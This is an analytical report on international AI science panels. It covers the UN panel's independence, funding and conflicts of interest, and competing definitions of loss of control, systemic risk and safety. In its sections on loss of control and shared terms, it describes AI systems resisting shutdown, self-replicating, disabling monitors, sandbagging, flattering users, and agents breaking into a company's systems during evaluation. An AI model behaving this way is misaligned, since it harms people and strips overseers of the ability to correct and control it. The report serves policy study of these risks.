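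Line-by-line approval slows reports down, but it probably explains only part of the delay. Governments also approve the summaries from IPBES, the biodiversity panel, yet it finishes a cycle in roughly half the time the IPCC needs, so much of the delay must come from other things, such as the size of the reports and the rounds of review. Oweke reports, however, that approval at the IPCC has become increasingly difficult as climate change has become more politicised. Even a short approval process would matter more for AI, because the report that the UN panel published on 1 July used figures that ran through May, and Ressa said that May already felt like "a while ago".

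Bengio firmly opposes involving governments, on the grounds that it reduces candour. He told reporters that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC summary. People who had seen that process advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. But the panel gave up some candour even without governments involved. Ressa, who called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", said the members built towards the centre. If they did, the most alarmed and most sceptical members both had to compromise.

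The AI panel's arrangement is therefore faster and avoids diplomatic bargaining over wording, but it leaves governments with little ownership of the findings. According to its disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government, so a minister who dislikes a finding can say that her country never agreed to it.

### Members who work for technology companies

The UN's official list, *Panel Members*, includes Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Oweke doubts whether the panel can keep its distance from the industry, and he probably has these four employees of US companies in mind. He adds that people have accused some big technology firms of suppressing their employees' research when the results were unfavourable. A fifth member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank,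 a state-controlled Russian bank that develops AI models.

The panel does have safeguards. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. Each member has also promised not to seek or accept instructions "from any Government or other source". This would cover instructions from an employer, but an employee of Meta could still avoid embarrassing the company without being told to. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and the official list of members gives their jobs but no declarations of interests.

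For example, the preliminary report's box on open-source AI discusses models from Meta, Google and Sberbank, each of which employs a member of the panel. A fair history of openly released models would probably mention Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma anyway, and the box also explains how difficult such models are to control. But readers can't tell who drafted the box or whether the three members recused themselves.

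The panel could have excluded company employees. Experts on the European Union's scientific panel for the AI Act should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models (European Union, 2025). The drawback of this rule is that companies employ many of the people who know most about the newest models. On a panel whose members have equal influence, four company employees out of 40 are probably tolerable if the other 36 members know their interests. Outsiders would be more easily convinced of this if they knew those interests too.

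### Missing rules and unexplained money

The most detailed criticism came a week after the preliminary report, in a Tech Policy Press article titled *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, stressed that they had found no evidence of capture, but objected that the panel asks the public to take its independence on trust. Dignum also sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In a submission to the UN, the AI Policy Lab (2025) had asked for an advisory board to oversee the panel and review its work. The resolution did not provide for one.

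The UN panel's weakest point is its procedure. Oweke says governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for a vague resolution that does not specify how the panel should make its rules. Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how members decide what goes into a report when they disagree. By contrast, the founding regulation for the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires members to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority, including rules on voting, and to review them at least every two years. The UN panel had only three months, and working without a rulebook lets it adapt. That was a fair excuse for a preliminary report, but the members need settled rules before they publish a full one.

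Donors are the next problem. The resolution told the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, so the panel depends partly on gifts. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the technology industry, gave cash or help in kind. The resolution called for such contributions to be public, and the panel did name the donors. But Tucker and colleagues wanted to know how much each had given and on what conditions. They also found it awkward that three rich countries and a technology fortune pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and large firms. (Tech Policy Press disclosed that it has received money from the same fund.)

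The secretariat might also influence the text, because the UN office that coordinates it has its own policies to promote. The UN says in its FAQ that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The three people who help with editing and drafting report to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only for administration. These arrangements are sensible and answer much of the worry about the secretariat, but they don't address the worry about donors.

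Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions and records of its deliberations, and to set out competing views, stating how strong the evidence is for each. They asked governments and the UN to create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for when a member must stand aside. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool and the scientists to be more firmly separated from the secretariat.

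Other bodies handle disclosure in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts each member's declaration in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. To match the IPCC, the AI panel would need someone other than its members to check their declarations, but it would not have to publish them.

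### Whose evidence and whose priorities

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of inconsistency, because its members warn that companies largely design the tests of their own systems but rely on evidence from developers, or from people close to them, for claims about what AI can do. The criticism is only partly fair. The report takes its benchmark scores from data compiled by Epoch AI and its estimate of how quickly AI agents are improving from METR, both research organisations that do not sell AI models. For other claims, the members cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents and seldom explain how much to discount them.

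The critics also argue that the report favours advanced AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The contents list doesn't really support this, since most of the eight headings under which the members summarise the evidence concern unequal access, human rights, the information people rely on, or the conditions that make AI useful. But the members do not explain how they chose or ranked their subjects, so readers will guess at the reasons from what they know of the panel's most famous member.

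Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, also campaigns on AI policy outside it. In July, speaking as co-chair, he declined to say whether the world needs an international body to examine new models. In October, he joined around 400 scientists in calling for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). He considers the two roles compatible, having told reporters in July that scientists should speak up on policy and that he and Ressa both do so.

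Independence does not guarantee neutrality, because even independent scientists have to choose their words, and some choices favour one side of an argument. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel made a political choice while trying to be neutral, because its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. A declaration of interests would not have prevented that choice.

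### Does it duplicate the International AI Safety Report?

To some extent it does, since both bodies review existing research with Bengio in the chair. They even share the term "evidence dilemma".

The UN does not argue very convincingly that the panel avoids duplicating other work. In its FAQ, it contrasts the panel's continuing work with "one-off reports" and claims that no existing body fills the same gap. It does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which had already had three editions when the panel published its first report. The panel's members are more careful, describing it as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. This is true but leaves out work done outside the UN.

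There are better arguments for having both reports. The UN panel's report covers agriculture, education, culture and children's rights, while the 2026 Safety Report covers a narrower subject at more than three times the length. Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report's text, but on the UN panel he is only one of two co-chairs elected by the other members. Someone who distrusts his judgement therefore has more reason to trust the UN report, at least on the risks that worry Bengio most.

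The two reports are not independent, though, because the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its claims about risk and governance, including the claim that assurance about safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. An official who finds that claim in both reports may think that two groups of scientists reached it separately, when the second group partly relied on the first.

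## How is a shared vocabulary made, and do the words mean the same thing everywhere?

Officials in London, Brussels, Beijing and New York now use many of the same words about AI, but don't always mean the same things by them. "AI system" has much the same definition in most places. "Loss of control" has at least five definitions, and an event that counts under one may not count under another. "Systemic risk" has nearly opposite meanings in the International AI Safety Report and in European law.

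### How a term spreads

Typically, somebody defines a term in a report or declaration, and others reuse it in later reports. Legislators, standards committees and companies then put it into documents that people have to follow. From then on the exact wording matters much more, because it can affect whether a company has broken a rule.

The definition of an AI system spread in this way. In November 2023, the OECD's members revised theirs to mean a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU put almost the same words into its AI Act in 2024. The UN panel kept most of them in its July 2026 report, which describes systems that infer how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions". The panel added "actions", which makes sense now that AI agents can send emails and run programs,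 and left out the OECD's reference to a system's objectives. These small changes are unlikely to confuse anybody.

Another phrase passed from the Bletchley declaration into the preamble to the EU's AI Act. In the declaration, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the preamble repeats those words as a concern that "international approaches" had identified. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most advanced models have to assess the risk of loss of control.

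Terms also spread because the same people work on several documents. The title page of the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of a working group and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the January 2025 Safety Report, as a vice-chair. At least four members of the UN panel besides Bengio had written part of the Safety Report or advised on it. This overlap saves a lot of time, but it also means that when three bodies adopt a term, that may only show that one circle of experts likes it.

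"Loss of control" has spread more widely than most shared terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found it in California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by two US senators and the EU code, all of which include duties for developers to assess and reduce the risk. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also finds it in some companies' safety policies and system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. A House of Lords Library briefing for the UK Parliament cites the Safety Report and writes of "active loss of control", a distinction found in that report. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk. Charlotte Stix also helped to write the 2026 Safety Report.

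Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define about 180 terms in their glossary, from "adoption" to "zero-day vulnerability", which makes it the longest list of definitions to come out of these bodies. They usually choose one meaning, but sometimes they note that there is no agreement. Under "open source model", for example, they say that people still disagree about which parts of a model a developer has to release.

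Even new and closely related definitions can differ on borderline cases. In the 2026 Safety Report's glossary, an AI agent pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". The UN panel defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has, and doesn't mention oversight. If a company's purchasing software places orders by itself while an employee watches every step, it is probably an agent under the UN panel's definition but possibly not under the Safety Report's. This difference could matter a good deal in a law with special duties for agents, though it matters little in a general discussion.

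### Five definitions of loss of control

The meaning of "loss of control" had changed before anybody wrote the term into law. A 2023 UK government paper included the gradual handing over of decisions, in which people give more control to harmful systems because they are cheaper than human decision-makers or work just as well. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, preserves the passage as a quotation in *Loss of control* and related entries. The interim Safety Report of May 2024 instead emphasised advanced AI agents that society can no longer "meaningfully constrain", even when they are clearly causing harm.

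The January 2025 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) defined loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In active loss of control, a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, such as by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The report dealt mostly with the active kind and warned that the field had no standard terminology for these scenarios.

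In the February 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues changed the last part of the definition of loss of control, so that regaining control now has to be "extremely costly or impossible". They also restricted their discussion to active cases and gave passive loss of control its own glossary entry. But they kept the 2025 wording in the glossary's main entry, so the 2026 edition contains both definitions.

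A case can fit one wording better than the other. Suppose an AI system copies itself into thousands of data centres, and the only way to stop it is to switch them all off. The path to regaining control is clear but extremely costly, so the case fits the new wording better than the old one. Now suppose engineers spend a week with no idea how to stop a system, then find a cheap fix. The old wording applied during that week because they had no clear path to regaining control, but in hindsight the new one probably didn't.

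In the EU's code of practice, Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They list possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The loss doesn't have to be permanent or hard to reverse. The definition covers models rather than whole systems, probably because the AI Act puts the relevant duties on the companies that supply models.

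**The UN panel's brief of September 2026.** The panel's first thematic brief uses "loss of control" for cases where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This is close to the EU wording, which is not very surprising, since Bengio worked on both. Because of the word "reliably", the definition covers a developer who can stop an agent nine times out of ten, even though she has not lost control in the ordinary sense.

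TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned in its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) that AI might in future acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This describes a danger and is not quite a definition. It is the only one of the five that mentions self-awareness. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does, without assuming that it is conscious. TC260 issued a second version in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the new version showed growing concern about loss of control.

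The table applies the five wordings to three invented cases. None of these bodies has ruled on such cases, so the answers are only the most natural reading of each text.

| Document | Agents escape from a test and staff stop them within days | A system copies itself so widely that stopping it would be ruinously expensive | People gradually hand decisions to AI that they can't supervise | Source |
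|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, January 2025 | Only while nobody can see how to stop them | Doubtful, because there is a way to stop it | Yes, as passive loss of control | Bengio |
| Safety Report, February 2026 | No | Yes | No, it has a separate entry | Bengio and colleagues |
| EU code, July 2025 | Probably | Yes | Probably not, if people can still switch the model off | Samwald and colleagues |
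| UN brief, September 2026 | Probably | Yes | Only if the AI is autonomous and people can't reliably stop it | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| China's framework, September 2024 | Doubtful, unless the agents try to take control from people | Yes | No | TC260 |

The first case resembles a real incident. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't seem to meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition of loss of control. Under the UN panel's wording, one could argue that humans had lost control until they stopped the agents. The panel was more cautious in its press release, where it wrote that the conditions that "could lead to loss of control" had come together. A newspaper could therefore report a loss of control and a minister could deny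 it, and both could cite a scientific report with Bengio's name on it.

The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, uses the term more broadly still. In its *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, loss of control can be active or passive, and can be local and reversible. Safety engineers instead study how a controller, whether a person or a machine, fails to keep a process within safe limits. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies this approach to AI. It starts with a simple arrangement and leaves harder cases for later, including systems with several AI agents or no single controller. Many AI researchers worry most about those harder cases.

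Stix and colleagues propose grading loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts. The lowest grade is a deviation from what people wanted, the next is a loss of control that people can still contain, and the highest is one they can't reverse. Grading seems more useful than arguing over a single threshold, because an official could accept that the Hugging Face breach belonged somewhere on the scale without accepting that humanity had lost control of AI.

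### Systemic risk, a false friend

The five definitions of loss of control describe related dangers, but "systemic risk" refers to different lists of dangers depending on the source.

The 2026 Safety Report defines systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Its two sections on them cover jobs and human autonomy. The January 2025 edition also put environmental damage, privacy, copyright and market concentration under this heading. The AI Act instead ties systemic risk to capabilities, defining it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".

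The EU code and the Safety Report use "systemic risks" for different things. Under the EU code, companies must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. None of these is in the Safety Report's chapter on systemic risks. The Safety Report puts loss of control under malfunctions and the other three under malicious use. Its systemic risks chapter covers topics such as job losses and AI companions, so it would be little help to a compliance officer preparing for the EU code.

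The EU term also depends on how powerful a model is. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, the code's chairs said a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations during training to help identify such models. The chairs expected only about 5 to 15 companies to come under these rules. A thousand small chatbots that together put many translators out of work could be a systemic risk in the Safety Report's sense, but none of them would come near the EU threshold.

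Even within the EU, the meaning took time to settle. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin complained that the drafters of the code had "seesawed" on it, and pointed out that early drafts had included infringements of fundamental rights on the main list. Under the final version, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, companies still have to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society more broadly. But they must identify these further risks themselves, whereas the four on the list are compulsory.

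Both full editions of the Safety Report include a glossary note warning that the AI Act uses the term differently. The note helps readers who check the glossary, but ministers mostly read summaries and may miss it. A different name, such as "societal risks", would have been clearer. It may be too late for the EU to change its term, which is written into law.

### "Anquan" and the two English words

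English has separate words for safety and security, and AI specialists use them differently. Bengio and colleagues define safety as an AI system being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is unsafe. Security means that the system can resist technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of its source code.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose, and they don't always choose the same word. China's framework has "Safety" in its English title. So does the second edition, which TC260 issued in both Chinese and English, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European standards project in China. But CADE's headline, *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, uses "security". A reader who saw both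 names could easily think that China had two frameworks.

Sometimes both translations of *anquan* appear in one title. A Chinese national standard for chatbots and similar services has the English title *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in a translation that CSET published. *Anquan* appears twice in the Chinese title, and the translator rendered it first as "security" and then as "safety". Each choice is sensible, but an English reader can't tell that the Chinese uses the same word both times.

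The larger difficulty is that *anquan* also includes control of information content, which Sheehan and Singer describe as an "unwavering focus" of the Chinese Communist Party. The Chinese standard treats text that encourages people to overthrow the state as a safety risk, alongside discrimination and breaches of privacy. If British and Chinese officials both promise to make chatbots safe, the Chinese officials may reasonably take the promise to include political censorship, which the British officials would not call safety. Choosing between "safety" and "security" as the translation would not solve this, because neither English word normally covers censorship.

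Like the Chinese term, German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Russian *bezopasnost* cover both safety and security. In many meetings English is the only language that separates the two, though people usually draft the text in English.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

The UK and the US have since dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, while Singapore and Japan have kept it. In February 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

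The UK is still working on AI safety, whether or not the United States is. Its institute studies whether models could copy themselves without permission, and in December 2025 it reported that some of the capabilities AI would need to evade human control were improving, according to the House of Lords Library. Most of this work counts as safety under the Safety Report's definitions. So does testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, because the definitions include misuse. The British government calls the same test security because it is concerned with the criminal or hostile state that might use the chatbot.

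But the new names did change what people could expect the institutes to do. "Safety" was vague enough to include a biased hiring program, an unreliable medical chatbot and a machine that nobody can switch off. "Security" fairly clearly excludes the hiring program, and the UK government said as much. "Standards" is narrower in another way, since it describes what the institutes produce rather than the danger. A researcher who studies discrimination would now find it harder to argue that her subject belongs in one of these institutes.

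The renaming also makes international documents slightly odd to read. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report sits in an institute for AI security, while China's committee on cybersecurity publishes a framework on AI safety. In Chinese, a translator could use *anquan* for both "safety" and "security", which would hide the London institute's change of name.

### What agreed terms make possible

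Shared terms are useful in practice mainly because they let people compare tests. If one laboratory counts a false statement as deception only when the model "intended" to deceive, and another counts every misleading answer, their results can't be compared. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which two teams can measure even if they disagree about whether a model can intend anything. Replacing "scheming" with "oversight evasion" in the 2026 list of dangerous capabilities was probably an improvement for a similar reason, since a tester can observe whether a model disables a monitor but has to guess whether it schemed.

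Two teams can share a definition of deception and still test their models on entirely different tasks. In January 2025, Bengio reported that the field still lacked widely accepted benchmarks for many of the capabilities that might undermine human control.

Incident reporting depends even more on definitions. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't. In January 2025, Bengio similarly described incident reporting as sharing cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harms". The 2026 glossary's definition is broader and includes cases in which a system failed or someone misused it "in a potentially harmful way".

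If a model under test disables its monitor and copies a file, and an engineer notices before anything else happens, the event belongs in an incident report under the 2026 glossary. The OECD would call it a hazard, and under the EU's rules it is probably not a "serious incident". If three agencies each used one of these definitions, their yearly totals would differ even if they reviewed the same events. A wider definition is better for learning, because aviation and medicine have gained a lot from reports of near misses, but a narrower one is easier to enforce.

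Regulators can't enforce a reporting deadline unless the incident that triggers it is precisely defined. According to the law firm BCLP, companies under the EU code have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Shared terms can also make rules compatible. A developer that sells in both California and Europe can, to some extent, use one assessment of loss of control for both authorities, because both sets of rules deal with the same broad danger. But it cannot reuse its reporting procedure. The California law makes loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident when it causes death or bodily injury, while companies under the EU code have to assess the risk before anyone is hurt.

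The lack of common terms also causes problems. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that governments have no common framework for loss of control risks and do not agree on the best warning signs, which makes it harder to notice trouble early.

### What a shared word can hide

A shared term can also make governments seem to agree more than they do. Suppose China, the EU and California all promised to prevent "loss of control". A Chinese official might think of a machine that becomes self-aware and takes power, a European official of a model that its developer can't reliably shut down, and a Californian official of an event in which somebody gets hurt. Each government could keep its promise as it understood the term and still accuse the others of breaking theirs.

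Diplomats sometimes choose vague terms on purpose, so that governments can sign a declaration they could never sign if they had to agree on details first. The declaration may then start work that produces better definitions. The vagueness of "issues of control" in 2023 probably did no harm and may have helped. Vagueness becomes a problem when people treat a signature as evidence that governments agree on substance, or when they copy the term into a rule without deciding what it means.

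One way to check whether parties mean the same thing by a term is to ask them about cases instead of definitions. Officials who can't agree on a definition of loss of control might still agree on which of ten invented incidents would count, and any disagreements would be easier to see.

### Who chooses the words

A more basic objection is that a few English-speaking institutions choose the vocabulary, and so decide in advance what the problem is. The Safety Report provides evidence for this in its glossary as well as in where its writers work. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the report dropped its glossary entries on "fairness" and on "ghost work", the hidden labour of people who label data for AI companies. It added entries on "sandbagging", when a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, and on "sycophancy", when a model flatters its users. These changes follow from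 the second edition's narrower scope. Even so, an official who learned the subject from the newer glossary would have no term for the work of labelling data.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, offered another meaning of safety in his foreword to the 2026 report. He wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and he called for fair access to computing power and data. In the glossary, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm. A medical chatbot that works well in English and not at all in Tamil could meet that definition, since a chatbot that people can't use will rarely hurt them. On Vaishnaw's view, something would still be wrong, because the chatbot excludes Tamil speakers. The UN panel's members raise a related worry that AI systems trained on the same large collections of data may favour dominant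 languages and perspectives, and much the same could be said of glossaries.

Somebody has to define terms first, and the Safety Report's definitions bind nobody. The EU gave "systemic risk" its own meaning, and the UN panel, with members from every region, defined loss of control differently from the Safety Report. China's TC260 included the danger of uncontrollable AI in its own framework and described it in its own terms. This is some evidence that loss of control is not just a British or Californian concern, though Chinese experts read the same English-language research as everyone else.

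The reply works better for what a word means than for which words get defined. A Brazilian or Kenyan institution can publish its own definition of safety, but ministers are more likely to read the one in a report that 30 governments helped to set up. The UN panel could help with fairly little effort by publishing its main terms in the UN's six official languages, with a note wherever a word has a different meaning in another major document or no exact translation. Bengio and colleagues already include such a note for "systemic risk", and "safety" needs one at least as much.

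## How do the reports weigh conflicting evidence, and can they keep up?

When studies disagree, these reports usually describe both results, suggest why they differ and identify what nobody has measured yet. Unlike climate science reports, they don't grade confidence on a fixed scale, so readers have to guess from the wording how sure the experts are. The February 2026 Safety Report was carefully hedged, but one of its headline figures was out of date within about three months. Shorter publications appear sooner, though fewer people check them first.

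### What counts as evidence

Bengio and colleagues drew on scientific, technical and socioeconomic research that appeared before December 2025. They did not require peer review, so they cite preprints (papers posted online before journal review) and AI companies' documents about their own models, as well as journal articles. A stricter rule would have excluded much of what is known about the newest models, because a model is often obsolete by the time a journal has reviewed a paper about it.

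The writers put an asterisk next to "industry-affiliated references" to warn readers about possible conflicts of interest. A reference gets one if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such a company. This simple rule helps, but it misses papers with exactly half their authors at a company and university studies that a company paid for. Readers also have to decide how much to discount a marked claim.

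The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks that may arise from future capabilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical arguments.

### What the writers do when studies disagree

The reports sometimes describe conflicting evidence without resolving it. Some studies found that software developers finish certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, though they believed it had made them more productive. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on how AI adds to human abilities "inconclusive" and explain that the benefit depends on the task and on the user's skill with AI.

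Other conflicts are smaller than they look. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no link between AI and overall employment. Several others found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, since a fall in one small group hardly shows up in a national total, and the writers present them as compatible.

The most difficult conflict concerns biological weapons. Researchers run *uplift studies*, which compare how well people do a task with AI and without it, usually using only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none. A newer one found that AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues seem to give the newer result more weight because the earlier studies were small, tested older models and may have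 used unrepresentative participants. That is reasonable, but Anthropic ran the newer study on its own model, and Bengio and colleagues accept that larger studies need to confirm such results.

The reports' writers weigh conflicting evidence using expert judgement rather than a set procedure. Reviewers in medicine often decide in advance which studies to include, grade each one and combine the results statistically. This would be hard to do with AI studies, because a study of a 2023 chatbot and a study of a 2025 agent don't really test the same thing. The writers could still explain their choices more often, as they did for the uplift studies.

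### Careful wording but no confidence scale

The chapter on biological and chemical risks states that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how much AI increases the overall risk. It describes the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed" and says it is "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk". It also cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. AI can therefore perform well on tests of laboratory knowledge, but how much this would help an attacker is still unknown.

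In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, and others think even human extinction is possible. The writers describe loss of control as a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They trace the dispute to three narrower ones, about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. This is probably the most useful way to handle the disagreement, because researchers can collect evidence on each question separately.

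Readers can't tell from the report how many experts think outcomes as bad as extinction are plausible. It cites six sources for that view and four for the opposite view, but the number of citations doesn't measure how the whole field is divided.

The climate panel, the IPCC, has one scale for confidence and another for likelihood. The five confidence levels, from very low to very high, reflect how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The likelihood terms have fixed meanings, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues define no such scale in their introduction or glossary. They use "plausible" and "likely" in their everyday senses, so two ministers could easily read the words differently.

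*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor can specify most failures in advance, so they list the ways it could fail, estimate the probability of each step towards failure, and combine the estimates. Nobody can specify most failures in advance for an AI system that performs many different tasks in open-ended settings. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risks therefore mostly express uncertainty through narrative and scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues find that this makes it hard to compare policies or set limits on risk. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the paper, also led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report.

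This is a good reason to omit a likelihood scale, but not a confidence scale, which needs no probabilities. The writers could have expressed high confidence that AI can provide detailed information relevant to biological weapons, and low confidence about how much this raises the chance of an attack. They more or less say so already, but a busy official has to read several pages to find it.

The report includes probabilities for some forecasts about capabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting skills, gave 8%, rising to 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The report has no similar figures for loss of control or a biological attack.

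Some of the report's own contributors would probably have objected to such figures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of human extinction have no comparable past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so their numbers look more scientific than they are.

Forecasts about capabilities are different because anyone can check them fairly soon. Experts surveyed for the 2026 report gave AI an even chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98% on a corrected version of the test's hardest tier. The experts had been much too cautious. Their error is embarrassing but informative, and it could be found only because they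 gave figures and dates instead of saying that "substantial uncertainty remains".

### Four scenarios for 2030

To show how much the future might vary, Bengio and colleagues included four scenarios that the OECD had developed in collaboration with them.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but are unreliable and need a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
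| Progress slows | Are useful assistants that can work on a computer, but can't robustly learn new skills | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, with high-level direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals by themselves | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

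The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible and did not say which was most likely. A government can test a policy against each of them. If a rule for AI agents works only when progress slows, for example, officials should know that before they adopt it. The scenarios also discourage ministers from treating one confident forecast as settled.

The OECD's scenarios are less useful for setting priorities. A finance minister can't spend equally on preparing for stagnation and for machines that replace most office workers, and she can't tell from the scenarios how to divide the money. They are also hard to disprove, since they cover almost everything that might happen by 2030. The OECD could make them more useful by stating what evidence in 2027 or 2028 would count against each one.

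### The evidence dilemma and its critics

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. Bengio and colleagues blame it mainly on gaps in scientific understanding and on companies' control of information. Commercial pressure and slow legislation make it worse, even when evidence exists.

The UN panel describes mainly one side of the dilemma. In its July 2026 report, the panel warned that by the time evidence exists, "it might be too late" for policymakers to decide. It did not mention the drawbacks of acting too early in that passage. The difference is small, but a reader of the UN version could conclude that governments should simply hurry.

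Stephen Casper and colleagues criticise the demand for strong evidence in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that governments need evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Casper also helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

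Biological weapons illustrate his argument well. Researchers who study how much AI helps people make such weapons risk breaking national security laws or international treaties, so they usually test harmless procedures instead. They can therefore lawfully collect less evidence on more dangerous questions, and a government that insisted on direct proof might have to wait for an attack before acting.

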